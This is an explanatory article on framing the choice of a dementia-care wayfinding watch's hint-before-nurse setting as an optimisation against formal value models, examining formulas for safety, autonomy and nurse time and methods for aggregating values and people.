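# Optimising an assistive system's strategy against a formal model of human values

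## Assistive systems, value models and the optimisation claim

An assistive system is a device or program that acts to help a person do what they are trying to do. Examples include reminder systems, care robots and navigation aids. The builder of such a system must decide how it should act in each situation it may encounter, and people other than the user often have a stake in that decision. The optimisation claim is the thesis that this choice becomes an ordinary engineering problem once someone has written a mathematical model of what the people affected value. The thesis comes from research on dementia care, where its working example is a smart watch for nursing home residents.

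### The watch and the number to be chosen

People with dementia can get lost inside their care home, and guiding them takes up much of the staff's time. *SimDem* (Shaukat, Hiller and colleagues, 2021) describes a watch that helps wearers find their way, and a computer program that simulates the watch, its wearers and the nurses. While a wearer is disoriented, the watch has a fixed probability of detecting this at each time step. When it does, it gives a directional hint. If the hint fails to put the wearer back on course, the watch waits for a set cooldown period and gives another. After a set number of consecutive failures, it sends the wearer's position to the nearest free nurse, who walks over and accompanies them to their destination.

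Shaukat, Põder and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring “Ethicality” of an Intelligent Assistive System*, illustrate this with a fictional resident, Mr. Alois. He sets out for a medical appointment at one o'clock, turns the wrong way, gets a hint and reaches the clinic on his own. On the way back he gets lost again, several hints fail, and the watch calls the staff.

Shaukat and colleagues use $n_{help}$ for the number of failed hints the watch allows before it calls a nurse, and vary it from 0 to 5. At 0, the watch calls as soon as it detects a problem. In their experiments, each hint had a 0.2 chance of working. If hints succeed or fail independently and nobody happens upon the resident in the meantime, a single hint resolves 20% of episodes and a series of up to five resolves $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Moving from one hint to five therefore cuts the share of episodes that need a nurse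 from 80% to about 33%. In that remaining third, the resident wanders through five failed hints, and the pauses between them, before anyone comes. Technical facts about the watch can't settle whether this is a good trade, because that depends on how much independence and nursing time matter compared with minutes spent lost.

### Terms

A *strategy* (called a "policy" in the technical literature) is the rule the system uses to choose what to do in each situation. The watch's rule is to give up to $n_{help}$ hints and then call a nurse, so choosing a strategy means choosing $n_{help}$.

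A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the system's actions affect. *AI-assisted ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) lists the interests at stake in a device of this kind: the resident's autonomy and safety, the caregivers' workload, and the home operator's interest in workforce efficiency, nursing quality and compliance with safety regulations. It also mentions privacy, including that of the other residents.

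A *value model* is a mathematical description that scores how far each value was respected in a course of events. In the nursing home, the input is an afternoon's records of who was where, who was lost, when the watch gave a hint and when a nurse arrived. The output is a number for each value, such as safety or autonomy. The formula that computes one of these numbers is the *operationalisation* of that value.

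A *behaviour model* describes how people act and how they respond to the system. In Shaukat and colleagues' simulation, residents have a limited memory for the squares of a floor plan. If they remember their destination, they take the shortest path to it. Otherwise, they explore the nearest squares they do not remember until a landmark, a hint or a nurse helps them find their way. Nurses stay at their station until they see a lost resident or get a call from a watch.

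A *simulation* is a program that models the system, the people and their surroundings, so that designers can score strategies without a real trial. Because much in it happens by chance, two runs from the same starting point will usually differ, so designers average the results of many runs. The average time that residents spend lost, for example, results from how the floor plan, memory, hints and nurses interact rather than from a setting, so designers have to run the program to find it.

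The *objective* is the single quantity that an optimiser maximises or minimises, calculated from the scores in the value model. Designers who cared only about safety could use the average safety score, but if they care about several values, they first have to combine the scores.

### Why anyone would simulate a nursing home

The researchers who made the optimisation claim had reasons to avoid the obvious way of choosing the number of hints, which is to give residents watches with different settings and see how they fare. They worked in EIDEC, a project on monitoring and assistive technologies in dementia care that the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded from January 2020 to June 2023. The project brought together ethicists, social scientists, engineers and computer scientists from Göttingen, Oldenburg and Rostock. One part of it was to develop a procedure for measuring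 how far an assistive system complies with stated values.

Schicktanz and colleagues object to early trials on two grounds. First, exposing vulnerable people to a prototype can itself be unethical. They cite COACH, which prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands but only frightened and angered some of its users. Second, the cost of testing many designs can easily exceed a project's budget.

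Schicktanz and colleagues also consider a simpler proposal: asking users how much support they would like. Some people with dementia cannot express a considered preference, and a preference expressed early may change as the disease progresses. Questions such as "How many times should the watch give hints before calling a caregiver?" are also abstract, and hardly anyone, with or without dementia, can foresee how a given answer would affect an ordinary day. A simulation can show stakeholders the consequences before they answer. Schicktanz and colleagues present simulation as a complement to asking people, not as a replacement for that or for later experiments with the real device.

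### The claim and its premises

Schicktanz and colleagues write that if one assumes a value model exists, finding the best assistive strategy is "conceptually a surprisingly well-defined task", because one can frame it as a standard optimisation problem.

The basic form of that problem is short. Write $\Pi$ for the set of available strategies and $\pi$ for one of them. Write $\tau$ for a course of events, $p(\tau \mid \pi)$ for the probability of that course of events when the system follows $\pi$, and $V(\tau)$ for the score that the value model assigns to it, with the separate values already combined into one number. The best strategy is then

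$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi)}\left[V(\tau)\right],$$

that is, the strategy whose resulting events have the highest expected score. The behaviour model, the workings of the device and the layout of the building together determine $p$. Nobody can usually calculate the expectation exactly, so the simulation estimates it: run the program $N$ times under a strategy, score each run and take the mean. Shaukat, Põder and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Compliance Quantification*, draw this as a circuit, in which mean scores for autonomy and safety over $N$ runs feed back into an automated search for a better strategy. With only six settings of the watch there is little to search. One simulates each setting a few hundred times and keeps the one with the highest mean.

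A well-defined problem is surprising here because much of the literature on machine ethics deals with how to get moral principles into a machine's own reasoning, by programming rules or training on examples, and its many disputes show no sign of ending. Scoring the events that a system brings about avoids those disputes. Shaukat and colleagues point out that the same scoring would work for a building whose architecture helps residents find their way, and a building does no moral reasoning. A well-defined problem has a determinate answer and a test for proposed answers, but it can still be very hard to solve.

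Schicktanz and colleagues do not set their argument out in steps, but it needs three premises:

1. A correct value model exists and is available in computable form.
2. The possible strategies are specified.
3. The simulation gives each strategy the score it would earn in reality.

Therefore optimisation can find the best strategy.

Nearly everything that people might dispute is in the premises. For a short list of strategies, the conclusion follows from them almost trivially, since one can score every strategy and take the highest. A long list also requires a workable search method.

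The value model is the assumption that Schicktanz and colleagues state openly, and their project's own findings show how hard it is to satisfy. The project's final report, *Ethical and Social Issues in Co-Intelligent Monitoring and Assistive Technologies*, by Schicktanz, Kirste and colleagues, describes interviews with ten people with dementia, ten relatives and ten health professionals, from which the researchers identified 44 values and grouped them into 18 core values. People with dementia also disagree among themselves. Some of those in the project's studies wanted directions from a device but did not want it to inform anyone else, while others were happy for it to track them and raise the alarm if that relieved their caregivers. A resident with the first view would find every call to a nurse intrusive, while one with the second would welcome an early call. Schicktanz and colleagues conclude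 that no single profile of values fits everybody. Each resident might still have a correct value model of their own, so this does not refute the premise, but people would have to construct and agree on a single value model for a nursing home. Shaukat and colleagues doubt that an agreed ordering of values need exist at all, and propose scoring the same strategy under several value models to see how much the verdict changes.

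The original passage omits the premise about strategies, perhaps because the design of the watch has already fixed the list. The premise matters because an optimum is only the best of the strategies considered. A rule that called a nurse at once near the front door but allowed five hints in a quiet corridor might beat all six settings of $n_{help}$, and optimising over those six would not find it.

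The conclusion does not require the simulation to score every strategy exactly, only to rank the best one first. A simulation that overstated every score by the same amount would still identify the right strategy. Schicktanz and colleagues accept that optimising demands more of a simulation than their other purposes do, and they say that their own model of the nursing home does not meet those demands.

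The claim is therefore entirely conditional, so a person can deny that values can be put into formulas without refuting it, and a manufacturer cannot use it to show that a particular watch is well adjusted. Assistance games, which are models from AI alignment theory in which a person and a system share one objective that only the person knows at the start, have a similar condition built in. Dementia care also makes the conditions unusually hard to check. The residents whose values the model should capture are often the least able to correct it, and checking the simulation's accuracy would require the same trials that the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary at the design stage.

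### Examining a value model and optimising a strategy

Schicktanz and colleagues separate two uses of the same simulation, developing a value model and finding optimal strategies. They say that their main claim concerns the first, and that they want optimal strategies "eventually". Their 2023 paper is therefore mostly not a defence of letting a computer work out the most ethical setting for a watch.

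Both uses rely on a method called ethical compliance quantification (ECQ), which scores a system's simulated behaviour against a stated value model. To examine a value model, one checks whether the scores it produces for a range of strategies make sense, and changes the formulas if they do not. A safety formula might, for instance, count a resident as unsafe while a nurse is walking beside them, a mistake that is easier to notice in a chart of results than in the formula itself. To optimise a strategy, one keeps the formulas fixed and changes the strategy until the score stops improving.

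These two activities need different things from the simulation. A single believable episode is enough to expose a bad formula, and it hardly matters how often such episodes occur in real nursing homes. But the choice between three hints and four depends almost entirely on how often things happen. Suppose a hint works one time in twenty, rather than one in five as the simulation assumed. Up to five hints would then resolve about 23% of episodes instead of 67%, which would remove most of the case for waiting but would not change how good the safety formula is.

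The two uses also have an order, because an optimiser needs a finished value model. Stakeholders first test the value model by comparing its scores with their own judgements about strategies, and the optimiser then uses it to choose a strategy for them. This need not be circular, because people can be confident about clear cases and unsure about others. They may be sure that leaving a lost resident to wander all afternoon is worse than sending someone after ten minutes, but have no settled view on whether three hints are better than four. The value model extends their judgements from the clear cases to the unclear ones. Agreement on the clear cases is some evidence that it does so correctly, but two formulas can rank all the clear cases the same way and still lead to different numbers of hints.

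## Turning values such as safety and autonomy into scores

According to Schicktanz and colleagues, a value model has three parts: a list of values, the events relevant to each value, and a formula that turns those events into a score. They illustrate this with the floor plan of an unbuilt care home. Suppose the planners care about efficiency and fairness. The relevant events are people's walks through the building. Efficiency could be the straight-line distance divided by the distance walked, and fairness the ratio of one person's efficiency to another's, with 1 as the best score. If two residents each go to a room 30 metres away, and one walks 40 metres while the other walks 60, their efficiencies are 0.75 and 0.5, and fairness is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

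This fairness formula is easy to criticise. A detour that a fit resident hardly notices can exhaust a frail one, and Schicktanz and colleagues expect that stakeholders would ask for a correction for fitness. They see this openness to criticism as an advantage of writing formulas down, because critics would find much less to object to in the word "fairness" alone. Some formulas don't need a measured quantity such as distance. If a requirement can only be met or broken, one can count how often the simulated runs break it.

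Ethical compliance quantification (ECQ) uses formulas to turn the record of each simulated run into one score per value. Because the records remain available, researchers can revise a formula and rescore the same runs.

### Choosing the values

One way to find the values is to ask the people concerned. In *Matching values to technology*, Köhler, Görß and colleagues (2022) describe the thirty interviews that produced the project's list of 44 values. They asked participants about daily life, the need for help and stays in hospitals or nursing homes, and inferred values from 167 passages in the answers. Ten of the 44 were missing from the literature they consulted, so a list based on published work alone would probably have had gaps.

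They also mapped how the values support or oppose one another. Caring and empathy had the most connections, but these could conflict with autonomy, for example when relatives became overprotective or someone entered a nursing home without consenting. Caring and empathy could also conflict with honesty, as when one woman told her husband that he was in rehabilitation although he was in a nursing home.

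Shaukat and colleagues started instead from the four principles of medical ethics in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They argue that the values stakeholders hold may not be the ones they ought to hold, and that a value can matter even if no stakeholder defends it. Their experiment left out non-maleficence and used the other three principles.

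They also advise choosing values that the available data can reveal, and mention general emotional well-being as one that might not qualify. This is sensible for a demonstration, but it means that the choice of values depends partly on what data are available. Caring and empathy, which are at the centre of the map from the interviews, have no counterpart in the experiment. A simulated nurse either guides a resident or doesn't, so the record of a run would look the same whether the nurse was kind or impatient.

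People can agree that a value matters but define it differently. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compared European dementia strategies and found that almost all of them emphasise autonomy, dignity and person-centred care, but that these terms mean different things in different countries. According to Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), designers may also mistake autonomy for a factual description of how people act and overlook that it is an ethical ideal.

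### The three formulas and the hint experiment

Shaukat and colleagues define a resident's autonomy as the percentage of time during which no nurse is guiding them:

$$\text{Autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{t_{guided}}{t_{total}}\right) \times 100.$$

They narrow justice to the allocation of nurses' time. Their formula for nurse efficiency gives the percentage of time during which a nurse is neither guiding a resident nor on the way to one:

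$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{t_{inactive}}{t_{total}} \times 100.$$

They narrow beneficence to travel efficiency, which compares the time a trip should take with the time it did take:

$$\text{Travel efficiency} = \frac{t_{nominal}}{t_{taken}} \times 100.$$

If a nurse guides Mr. Alois for 30 minutes of a five-hour run, his autonomy is 90%. If he takes 12 minutes for a 3-minute walk to the clinic, that trip's travel efficiency is 25%.

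The experiment had five simulated residents and three nurses. Each resident had six appointments, such as a meal or therapy, in different parts of the home. The researchers varied how readily residents became disoriented, in five steps from never to always, and set the watch's chance of detecting disorientation at each time step to either 0.5 or 0.2. Each hint had a fixed 0.2 chance of success. They ran the simulation for each setting of the watch, from zero to five hints, and also without watches for comparison.

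As the number of hints rose, nurses guided residents less, so the autonomy of all five residents went up. Autonomy was higher with four or five hints than without a watch. Nurses also had more free time when the watch waited longer, although they had the most when there was no watch. Travel efficiency was generally higher with the watch, but the number of hints had no significant effect on it.

Shaukat and colleagues say that these results show a trade-off between autonomy, justice and beneficence. There is a trade-off between having a watch and having none, since the watch helps residents reach their appointments but takes up nurses' time. There is hardly any among the watch's six settings, because two of the scores improve with every additional hint and the third barely changes. An optimiser using only these scores would choose five hints, the most the experiment allowed, whatever the weights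 on the three values (as long as autonomy or nurse efficiency had some weight). The obvious argument against waiting through more hints is that a lost resident may come to harm, but the experiment left out non-maleficence, the principle that covers such harm.

### What the formulas reward in extreme cases

In extreme cases, the autonomy formula gives a full score to residents who clearly lack autonomy. If a resident is lost all day and no nurse comes, $t_{guided}$ is zero and the autonomy score is 100%. A resident whom the staff have locked in his room also scores 100%. Shaukat and colleagues call their definitions "over simplified" and say that autonomy might not reduce to a rule about nurses' guidance.

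The formula measures independence from nurses, which is only one part of what people mean by autonomy. If a resident asks a nurse to walk with her and the nurse does, her score falls even though she got what she asked for. The formula suits residents who want nobody else informed, but not those who welcome an early call to a nurse, since accepting that help can be part of how they have chosen to live.

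Nurse efficiency has a different problem: its formula gives the same score to a nurse whom nobody needs and a nurse who doesn't know that somebody needs her. The score would reach 100% in a home where the nurses never left their station and never answered a call. Without the watch, nurses are inactive most of the time because they don't know who is lost, and Shaukat and colleagues remark that one might conclude from this that the watch does nothing for efficiency.

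The formula still has a reasonable basis. The simulated nurses have no other work, so their inactive time represents time that real nurses could spend on other care. Schicktanz and colleagues use much the same quantity in their experiment and call it "fairness", because a nurse who spends less time guiding people has more time for things such as social contact. The time that nurses do not spend on guidance has thus served as a measure of justice, efficiency and fairness within a single project.

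Travel efficiency rewards punctual arrival, which some stakeholders reject as a measure of good care. For *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies* (2024), Köhler, Perry and colleagues held group discussions with thirteen people, two of whom had dementia. The others included relatives, care staff, researchers and an ethicist. Participants said that accompanying someone to an appointment has more ethical value than just making sure they arrive at the right place on time, because the caregiver can talk to them and see how they are.

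Suppose Mr. Alois walks to the clinic in five minutes, once alone and once with a nurse who chats with him and notices that he is short of breath. Both trips score the same on travel efficiency, but the solitary trip scores higher on autonomy and nurse efficiency. The three formulas together therefore favour the solitary trip, whereas the participants' remark implies that the accompanied one is better. The participants did accept technology that saves time for personal contact, but the nurse efficiency formula counts only the time saved, not whether anyone spends it with a resident.

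### The correction to the safety score

Schicktanz and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in one of their own formulas. They wanted to know how the number of hints affects residents' safety, and began by treating all the time that a resident spends disoriented as unsafe:

$$\text{Unsafe share}_1 = \frac{t_{disoriented}}{t_{total}}.$$

Across 1,809 simulation runs, calling a nurse at once scored lower on safety under this formula than waiting for five hints to fail. That contradicts common sense, because the longer the watch waits, the longer a disoriented resident can wander alone.

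The formula went wrong because it counted every minute of disorientation as unsafe, even when a nurse was walking with the resident. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the watch calls a nurse at once, she arrives after two minutes, and she walks with Mr. Alois for eight minutes while he is still disoriented. The formula counts ten unsafe minutes. If the watch instead keeps giving hints and one works after six minutes, the formula counts only six. It therefore rates waiting as safer, although waiting leaves him alone for six minutes instead of two.

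Schicktanz and colleagues therefore changed the formula so that it counted only the time during which a resident was disoriented and no nurse was guiding them:

$$\text{Unsafe share}_2 = \frac{t_{disoriented\ and\ unguided}}{t_{total}}.$$

With this formula, calling a nurse at once scored as safer than waiting. In the plot, relying on nurses without a watch was less safe than every setting of the watch, and safer only than giving no help.

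The correction also revealed a conflict that the three formulas of Shaukat and colleagues had not captured. Waiting longer gives nurses more time for other care but leaves residents lost and alone for longer. Schicktanz and colleagues consider both the simulation and the formulas too simple for this result to guide how a real watch is set.

### What a plausibility check can catch

The check works when people are confident about the right answer before they see the scores. It is especially good at finding formulas that give higher scores to worse behaviour. In *Ethical Compliance Quantification*, the diagram of the method defines "autonomy" as the share of time that a nurse guides a resident, but the text treats the same share as a violation of autonomy. An optimiser that maximised the diagram's formula would have nurses guide residents as much as possible, and a plot of the scores would show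 this immediately.

An implausible plot does not prove that the formula is wrong, because the program might contain an error or people's expectations might be mistaken. Schicktanz and colleagues corrected the formula because a resident with a nurse beside them is safe whether or not the resident knows where they are. That reason did not depend on the result they wanted. If they had adjusted the formula until it gave the expected order, its agreement with common sense would have been worthless as evidence.

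How much depends on intuition becomes clear from a comparison within the same project. The work with the mislabelled diagram also scores the watch with two formulas for violations of autonomy and two for violations of safety:

| Value | What counts as a violation | Effect of allowing more hints |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy I | Share of time a nurse guides the resident | Autonomy improves |
| Safety I | Number of times the resident is disoriented and gets neither a hint nor a nurse | Safety worsens |
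| Autonomy II | Number of hints plus number of times a nurse guides the resident | Autonomy worsens |
| Safety II | Average time until the resident regains orientation | Safety improves |

The first formula for each value leads to the conclusion that more hints are good for autonomy and bad for safety, and the second leads to the opposite conclusion, even though the simulated residents behave the same way in both cases.

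Safety II has much in common with the formula that Schicktanz and colleagues rejected. Both count time spent disoriented whether or not a nurse is present, and both favour waiting. Yet *Ethical Compliance Quantification* offers Safety II as a legitimate option, explaining that more hints give residents more opportunity to recover. This has some merit, because a resident who has regained their bearings can carry on alone, while one who was only escorted may be lost again soon after the nurse leaves. The intuition that rules out Safety II therefore depends on a particular view of what safety is, and someone with a different view could see nothing wrong with the same plot.

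Interviews can help to choose between rival formulas. Autonomy II treats every hint as an intrusion, which fits poorly with what some people said, that they wanted directions from a device and objected only to its informing others. The formula might still suit someone who did not want the watch at all.

Other mistakes are not visible in the plot, because the scores can still change with the number of hints as expected. The corrected safety formula counts a minute alone in a quiet corridor the same as a minute alone at the top of a staircase. It also counts a resident who falls while fully oriented as safe, although participants in the 2024 discussions that Köhler and colleagues held associated safety mainly with physical integrity and named falls among the threats to it. A plot also won't reveal a missing value, since it shows only the values included in the model.

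A formula can rank every pair of days correctly and still lead to the wrong strategy. Suppose one strategy leaves a resident unsafe for 10% of every day, while another leaves him perfectly safe on nine days out of ten and unsafe for 80% of the tenth. The average unsafe share is 0.10 for the first strategy and 0.08 for the second, so the second looks better. Squaring each day's unsafe share before averaging keeps any two days in the same order, because a larger share has a larger square. But the averages become 0.01 and 0.064, so the first strategy looks much better. To choose between the two formulas, people have to say how much worse one very bad day is than several slightly bad ones, and asking them which of two days was safer will not reveal this.

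### Whether every value can have a formula

Many people would object that values such as dignity or autonomy cannot be quantified. Shaukat and colleagues partly agree. They write that quantifying values isolates and standardises them and takes them out of context, and that anyone who does it has to keep the complexity of real situations in mind.

Schicktanz and colleagues challenge anyone who objects that a value cannot be quantified to find a case in which a proposed formula conflicts with that value. If people can't find a formula, or can't agree on one, they have learned that their own ideas about the value are inconsistent or ambiguous, which is not a problem the machine created.

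This is a good answer to someone who rejects formulas without looking at any. It replaces a general dispute with a search for particular cases, and that search has already improved the safety score. The two trips to the clinic are such a case. A defender of the formulas could add a score for companionship in response, such as the number of minutes a nurse and a resident spend together, but this would reward a nurse for taking a needlessly long route. The defender could correct for that too, and the critic could look for another case.

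After such a series of corrections, the defender may think that the formula is getting closer to the value, and the critic that no formula could capture it. A few rounds cannot settle this disagreement. A formula that nobody has refuted may still be wrong, since it may have had few critics, especially among residents with advanced dementia. Some counterexamples also depend on events that the simulation leaves out, such as a nurse's tone of voice. Changing the formula would not be enough to address that example, because the simulation would also have to include speech.

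On a stricter version of the objection, some afternoons are not comparable. Suppose a daughter compares two afternoons in terms of her father's autonomy. On afternoon $A$, he wandered for twenty minutes but found his own way. On afternoon $B$, he asked for a nurse, and one came. She thinks neither was better. She also thinks that $A^+$, an afternoon like $A$ except that he found his way after nineteen minutes, would have been slightly better than $A$ but still not better than $B$.

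No single score $f$ can represent all of these judgements. If neither $A$ nor $B$ is better, then $f(A) = f(B)$. If $A^+$ is better than $A$, then $f(A^+) > f(A)$. It follows that $f(A^+) > f(B)$, which she denies. One reply is that a precise comparison exists and she is merely unsure what it is. Another is to split autonomy into two scores, one for managing alone and one for getting the help one asks for. ECQ allows this because it can report any number of scores separately, but an optimiser needs them combined, which brings back the same problem.

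Schicktanz and colleagues also write that a simulation can measure how much a device intervenes but can't show which level of intervention is morally better. The challenge to produce a counterexample therefore defeats the claim that formulas can capture nothing of a value, but a critic can still say that a particular formula captures too little to optimise. That is true of the three formulas in the hint experiment, judging by the two trips to the clinic.

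### Stated values, choices and interests

A counterexample must rest on evidence about what residents value. What they say, what they choose and what is good for them can all serve as evidence, but these may conflict. Suppose Mr. Alois tells an interviewer that the staff should not know when he is lost, which counts against calling a nurse at all. Yet he goes gladly with a nurse when one turns up, which suggests that he doesn't mind. His doctor would like him to practise finding his own way, which favours giving several hints before calling a nurse.

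Schicktanz and colleagues point out that a person may judge a situation differently when remembering it than while experiencing it. This matters a great deal in dementia, because a resident who was frightened for ten minutes and has forgotten it by dinner may say the afternoon went well. A formula based on such reports would leave out the fright.

Choices avoid some of the problems of interviews, and research on AI alignment already uses them widely. A research brief from the Munich institute IEAI (2026) describes methods that infer how an AI system should behave from revealed preferences, which are the preferences people show through their choices. In the nursing home, residents might reveal theirs by following a hint, waving a nurse away or taking off the watch. But a person who ignores a hint may not have understood it. In the 2024 discussions reported by Köhler and colleagues, a participant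 with dementia said that many of those affected don't understand phones and smartwatches at all.

Participants also objected to nudging, which they took to mean covertly steering people's decisions. If a device influences what residents choose, their choices are poor evidence of what they would have wanted without it. The hint experiment could not have used residents' choices as evidence anyway, because its simulated residents always accept a nurse's guidance. Participants wanted users to be able to refuse a device's help, even if refusing made them somewhat less safe. An autonomy formula that counted how often the system or the staff overrode a refusal would better reflect that wish, but it would have nothing to count in a simulation where residents never refuse.

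What is good for residents may differ from what they ask for and what they enjoy. Some participants feared that technology that takes over too many tasks would speed up cognitive decline and dependence. If they are right, a resident could ask for an immediate escort every time, enjoy the company and still be worse off a year later. A formula that covers a single simulated run would miss this. Someone also has to judge what is good for a resident, and relatives or staff who do so may become overprotective. Caring came into conflict with autonomy in this way in the 2022 interviews by Köhler and colleagues.

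A value model can use different kinds of evidence for different values. Safety is largely a matter of what is good for a person. Someone who doesn't notice a staircase is in danger whatever they say, so a record of falls would be better evidence than the resident's opinion. For autonomy, the resident's opinion should count for much more. If Mr. Alois complains that the watch keeps sending people after him, an autonomy score of 90% does not answer his complaint.

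Mr. Alois's opinion may also change as his disease progresses and he gains experience with the watch. Schicktanz and colleagues, who kept the values of their simulated residents constant, conclude that someone will have to reassess the watch after its introduction and adapt it to each wearer. The formulas may then need changing as well as the number of hints, and by that time Mr. Alois may no longer be able to explain what is wrong with the old formulas.

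## Combining several values and several people into one objective

The formulas for safety, autonomy and nurses' time give each setting of the watch several scores, but an optimiser needs a single ranking. Any two strategies must either tie or have one rank above the other. The ranking must also be consistent, so if five hints rank above three and three rank above one, five must rank above one. Separate scores rank two strategies only when one *dominates* the other, meaning it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. If calling a nurse at once is safer but waiting leaves her more time, neither strategy dominates.

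To rank those two, someone has to judge how much of one value is worth giving up for another. People who agree on which values matter can still disagree about this. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 researchers and health professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. The interviewees largely shared the same ethical priorities but differed on how to resolve conflicts between them. For example, one doctor worried that giving patients a pet-shaped robot meant deceiving them, while another participant thought it mattered most that the person felt comfortable.

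### The Pareto set

The *Pareto set* contains every strategy that no other available strategy dominates. An optimiser can ignore the rest, since replacing a dominated strategy with one that dominates it improves at least one value without worsening any other.

This rarely leaves a single strategy. When Schicktanz and colleagues used their corrected safety score, waiting longer gave nurses more time for other care but made residents less safe. As long as each extra hint changes both scores, all six settings of the watch are in the Pareto set. The set also includes leaving residents completely unattended, which the researchers simulated for comparison. This was the least safe strategy, but it gives nurses the most time possible for other work. Being in the Pareto set is therefore only a weak reason to choose a strategy.

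### Weights and the scale of a score

The most common way to rank the remaining strategies is a weighted sum. If $v_k(\tau)$ is the score for value $k$ in a course of events $\tau$, and $w_k$ is a positive weight, the combined score is

$$V(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(\tau).$$

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the score it multiplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calling a nurse at once leaves each resident lost and alone for 2 minutes a day and takes 16 minutes of a nurse's time. Waiting for five hints to fail leaves each resident alone for 10 minutes and takes 6 minutes of a nurse's time. A lower total is better. With a weight of 1 on each quantity, calling at once totals 18 and waiting totals 16, so waiting is better. If someone now records nurses' time in hours and keeps the weights at 1, calling at once totals about 2.3 and waiting totals 10.1, so calling at once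 is better even though nobody's values have changed.

An optimiser therefore cannot follow the instruction "Safety and nurses' time are equally important" without an exchange rate between the two. In this example, waiting saves 10 minutes of a nurse's time but leaves a resident alone for 8 minutes longer. That makes waiting better only if sparing a resident one minute alone is worth less than 1.25 minutes of a nurse's time, and people can at least discuss whether it is.

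The shortcut of rescaling every score so that the worst available strategy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then using equal weights, lets an option that nobody would choose change how the others rank. In the example, calling at once would get 1 for safety and 0 for nurses' time, and waiting would get the reverse, so they would tie. If we add the option of leaving residents unattended, with 120 minutes alone and no nurse's time, waiting gets about 0.93 for safety and 0.63 for nurses' time, a total of 1.56, while calling at once still totals 1. Waiting now wins clearly, because the difference between 2 and 10 minutes alone has become a small fraction of the safety scale.

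### When a weighted sum fits a person's preferences

Even with sensible units, a weighted sum may misrepresent what someone wants. Multi-attribute utility theory gives the conditions under which a weighted sum fits, and its standard textbook is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* follows that book and treats the form of a person's utility function as a consequence of the independence conditions their preferences satisfy.

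One of these conditions is utility independence, which Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced. Safety is utility independent of autonomy if a person's choices between gambles on safety stay the same whatever the level of autonomy, provided that the gambles don't affect it. Suppose this holds in both directions, and write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the person's utilities for safety and autonomy, each running from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The combined utility then has the form

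$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\, u_1 u_2.$$

A weighted sum is the special case in which $k_1 + k_2 = 1$ and the last term disappears. It requires a stronger condition called additive independence, which means that the person cares only about the separate probabilities of each level of safety and each level of autonomy, and not about which levels occur together.

Two coin tosses test this. With the first coin, heads brings a day that is both safe and independent, and tails a day that is neither. With the second, heads brings a safe day without independence, and tails an independent day without safety. Each coin gives a 50% chance of safety and a 50% chance of independence, so any weighted sum rates them equally. Suppose Mr. Alois's daughter thinks that safety is worth little to her father if someone follows him everywhere, and that independence is worth little if he is in danger.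 She prefers the first coin, which no choice of weights can represent, but the last term of the formula can if its coefficient is positive.

Keeney also discusses using such formulas as approximations when people's preferences don't meet the conditions. Such an approximation may be good enough if the available strategies are similar, but it is riskier when some are extreme.

### A compromise that no weights select

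Suppose three strategies score $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.45, 0.45)$ on safety and autonomy. The first is perfectly safe and allows no autonomy, the second does the opposite, and the third is a compromise. All three are in the Pareto set. Many people would choose the compromise, but it never has the highest weighted sum. With weights $w$ and $1 - w$, the three totals are $w$, $1 - w$ and $0.45$, and at least one of the first two is always 0.5 or more.

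On a graph, the compromise lies just below the straight line between the two extremes, and maximising a weighted sum can never select a point below that line. Searching over all possible weights would therefore miss the compromise, even though such a search might look neutral.

If only long-run averages matter, there is a good argument that the compromise really is inferior, as weighted sums imply. Following each extreme strategy on alternate days would give average scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is better on both values than the compromise's $(0.45, 0.45)$. The daughter would reject this argument because every one of those days would be bad on one value or the other. Her utility function, with say $k_1 = k_2 = 0.3$, gives each extreme day 0.3 and a compromise day about 0.35. To respect her view, designers have to combine the scores for each run before averaging over runs, because averaging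 first would make the alternating strategy look like a steady compromise.

The scale of the scores may also be the problem. If 0.45 is the share of the day that a resident spends safe, it need not be worth 45% of a fully safe day. Taking the square root of each score before adding them gives the most value to the first improvements. Each extreme then totals 1 and the compromise about 1.34. Adding up scores can therefore still favour the compromise, if the scores are suitably rescaled first.

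### Harsanyi's argument for a sum over people

A value model that covers a whole nursing home has to combine people as well as values. John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so by addition in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem for a fixed group of people and for lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It has three premises:

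1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem concludes that a sum of individual expected utilities can represent the overall ranking. The reasoning is roughly as follows. By the third premise, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the individual expected utilities. By the first two premises, overall value and individual utilities are all averages over possible outcomes, so the rule that derives overall value from individual utilities has to be linear.

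This does not show that everyone counts equally. A person's utility function has no natural unit, since multiplying it by ten changes none of their choices. As Greaves points out, the sum represents the overall ranking only if we choose each person's scale suitably, and that choice determines how much each person counts. A nursing home could satisfy all three premises while giving one resident a hundred times the weight of another.

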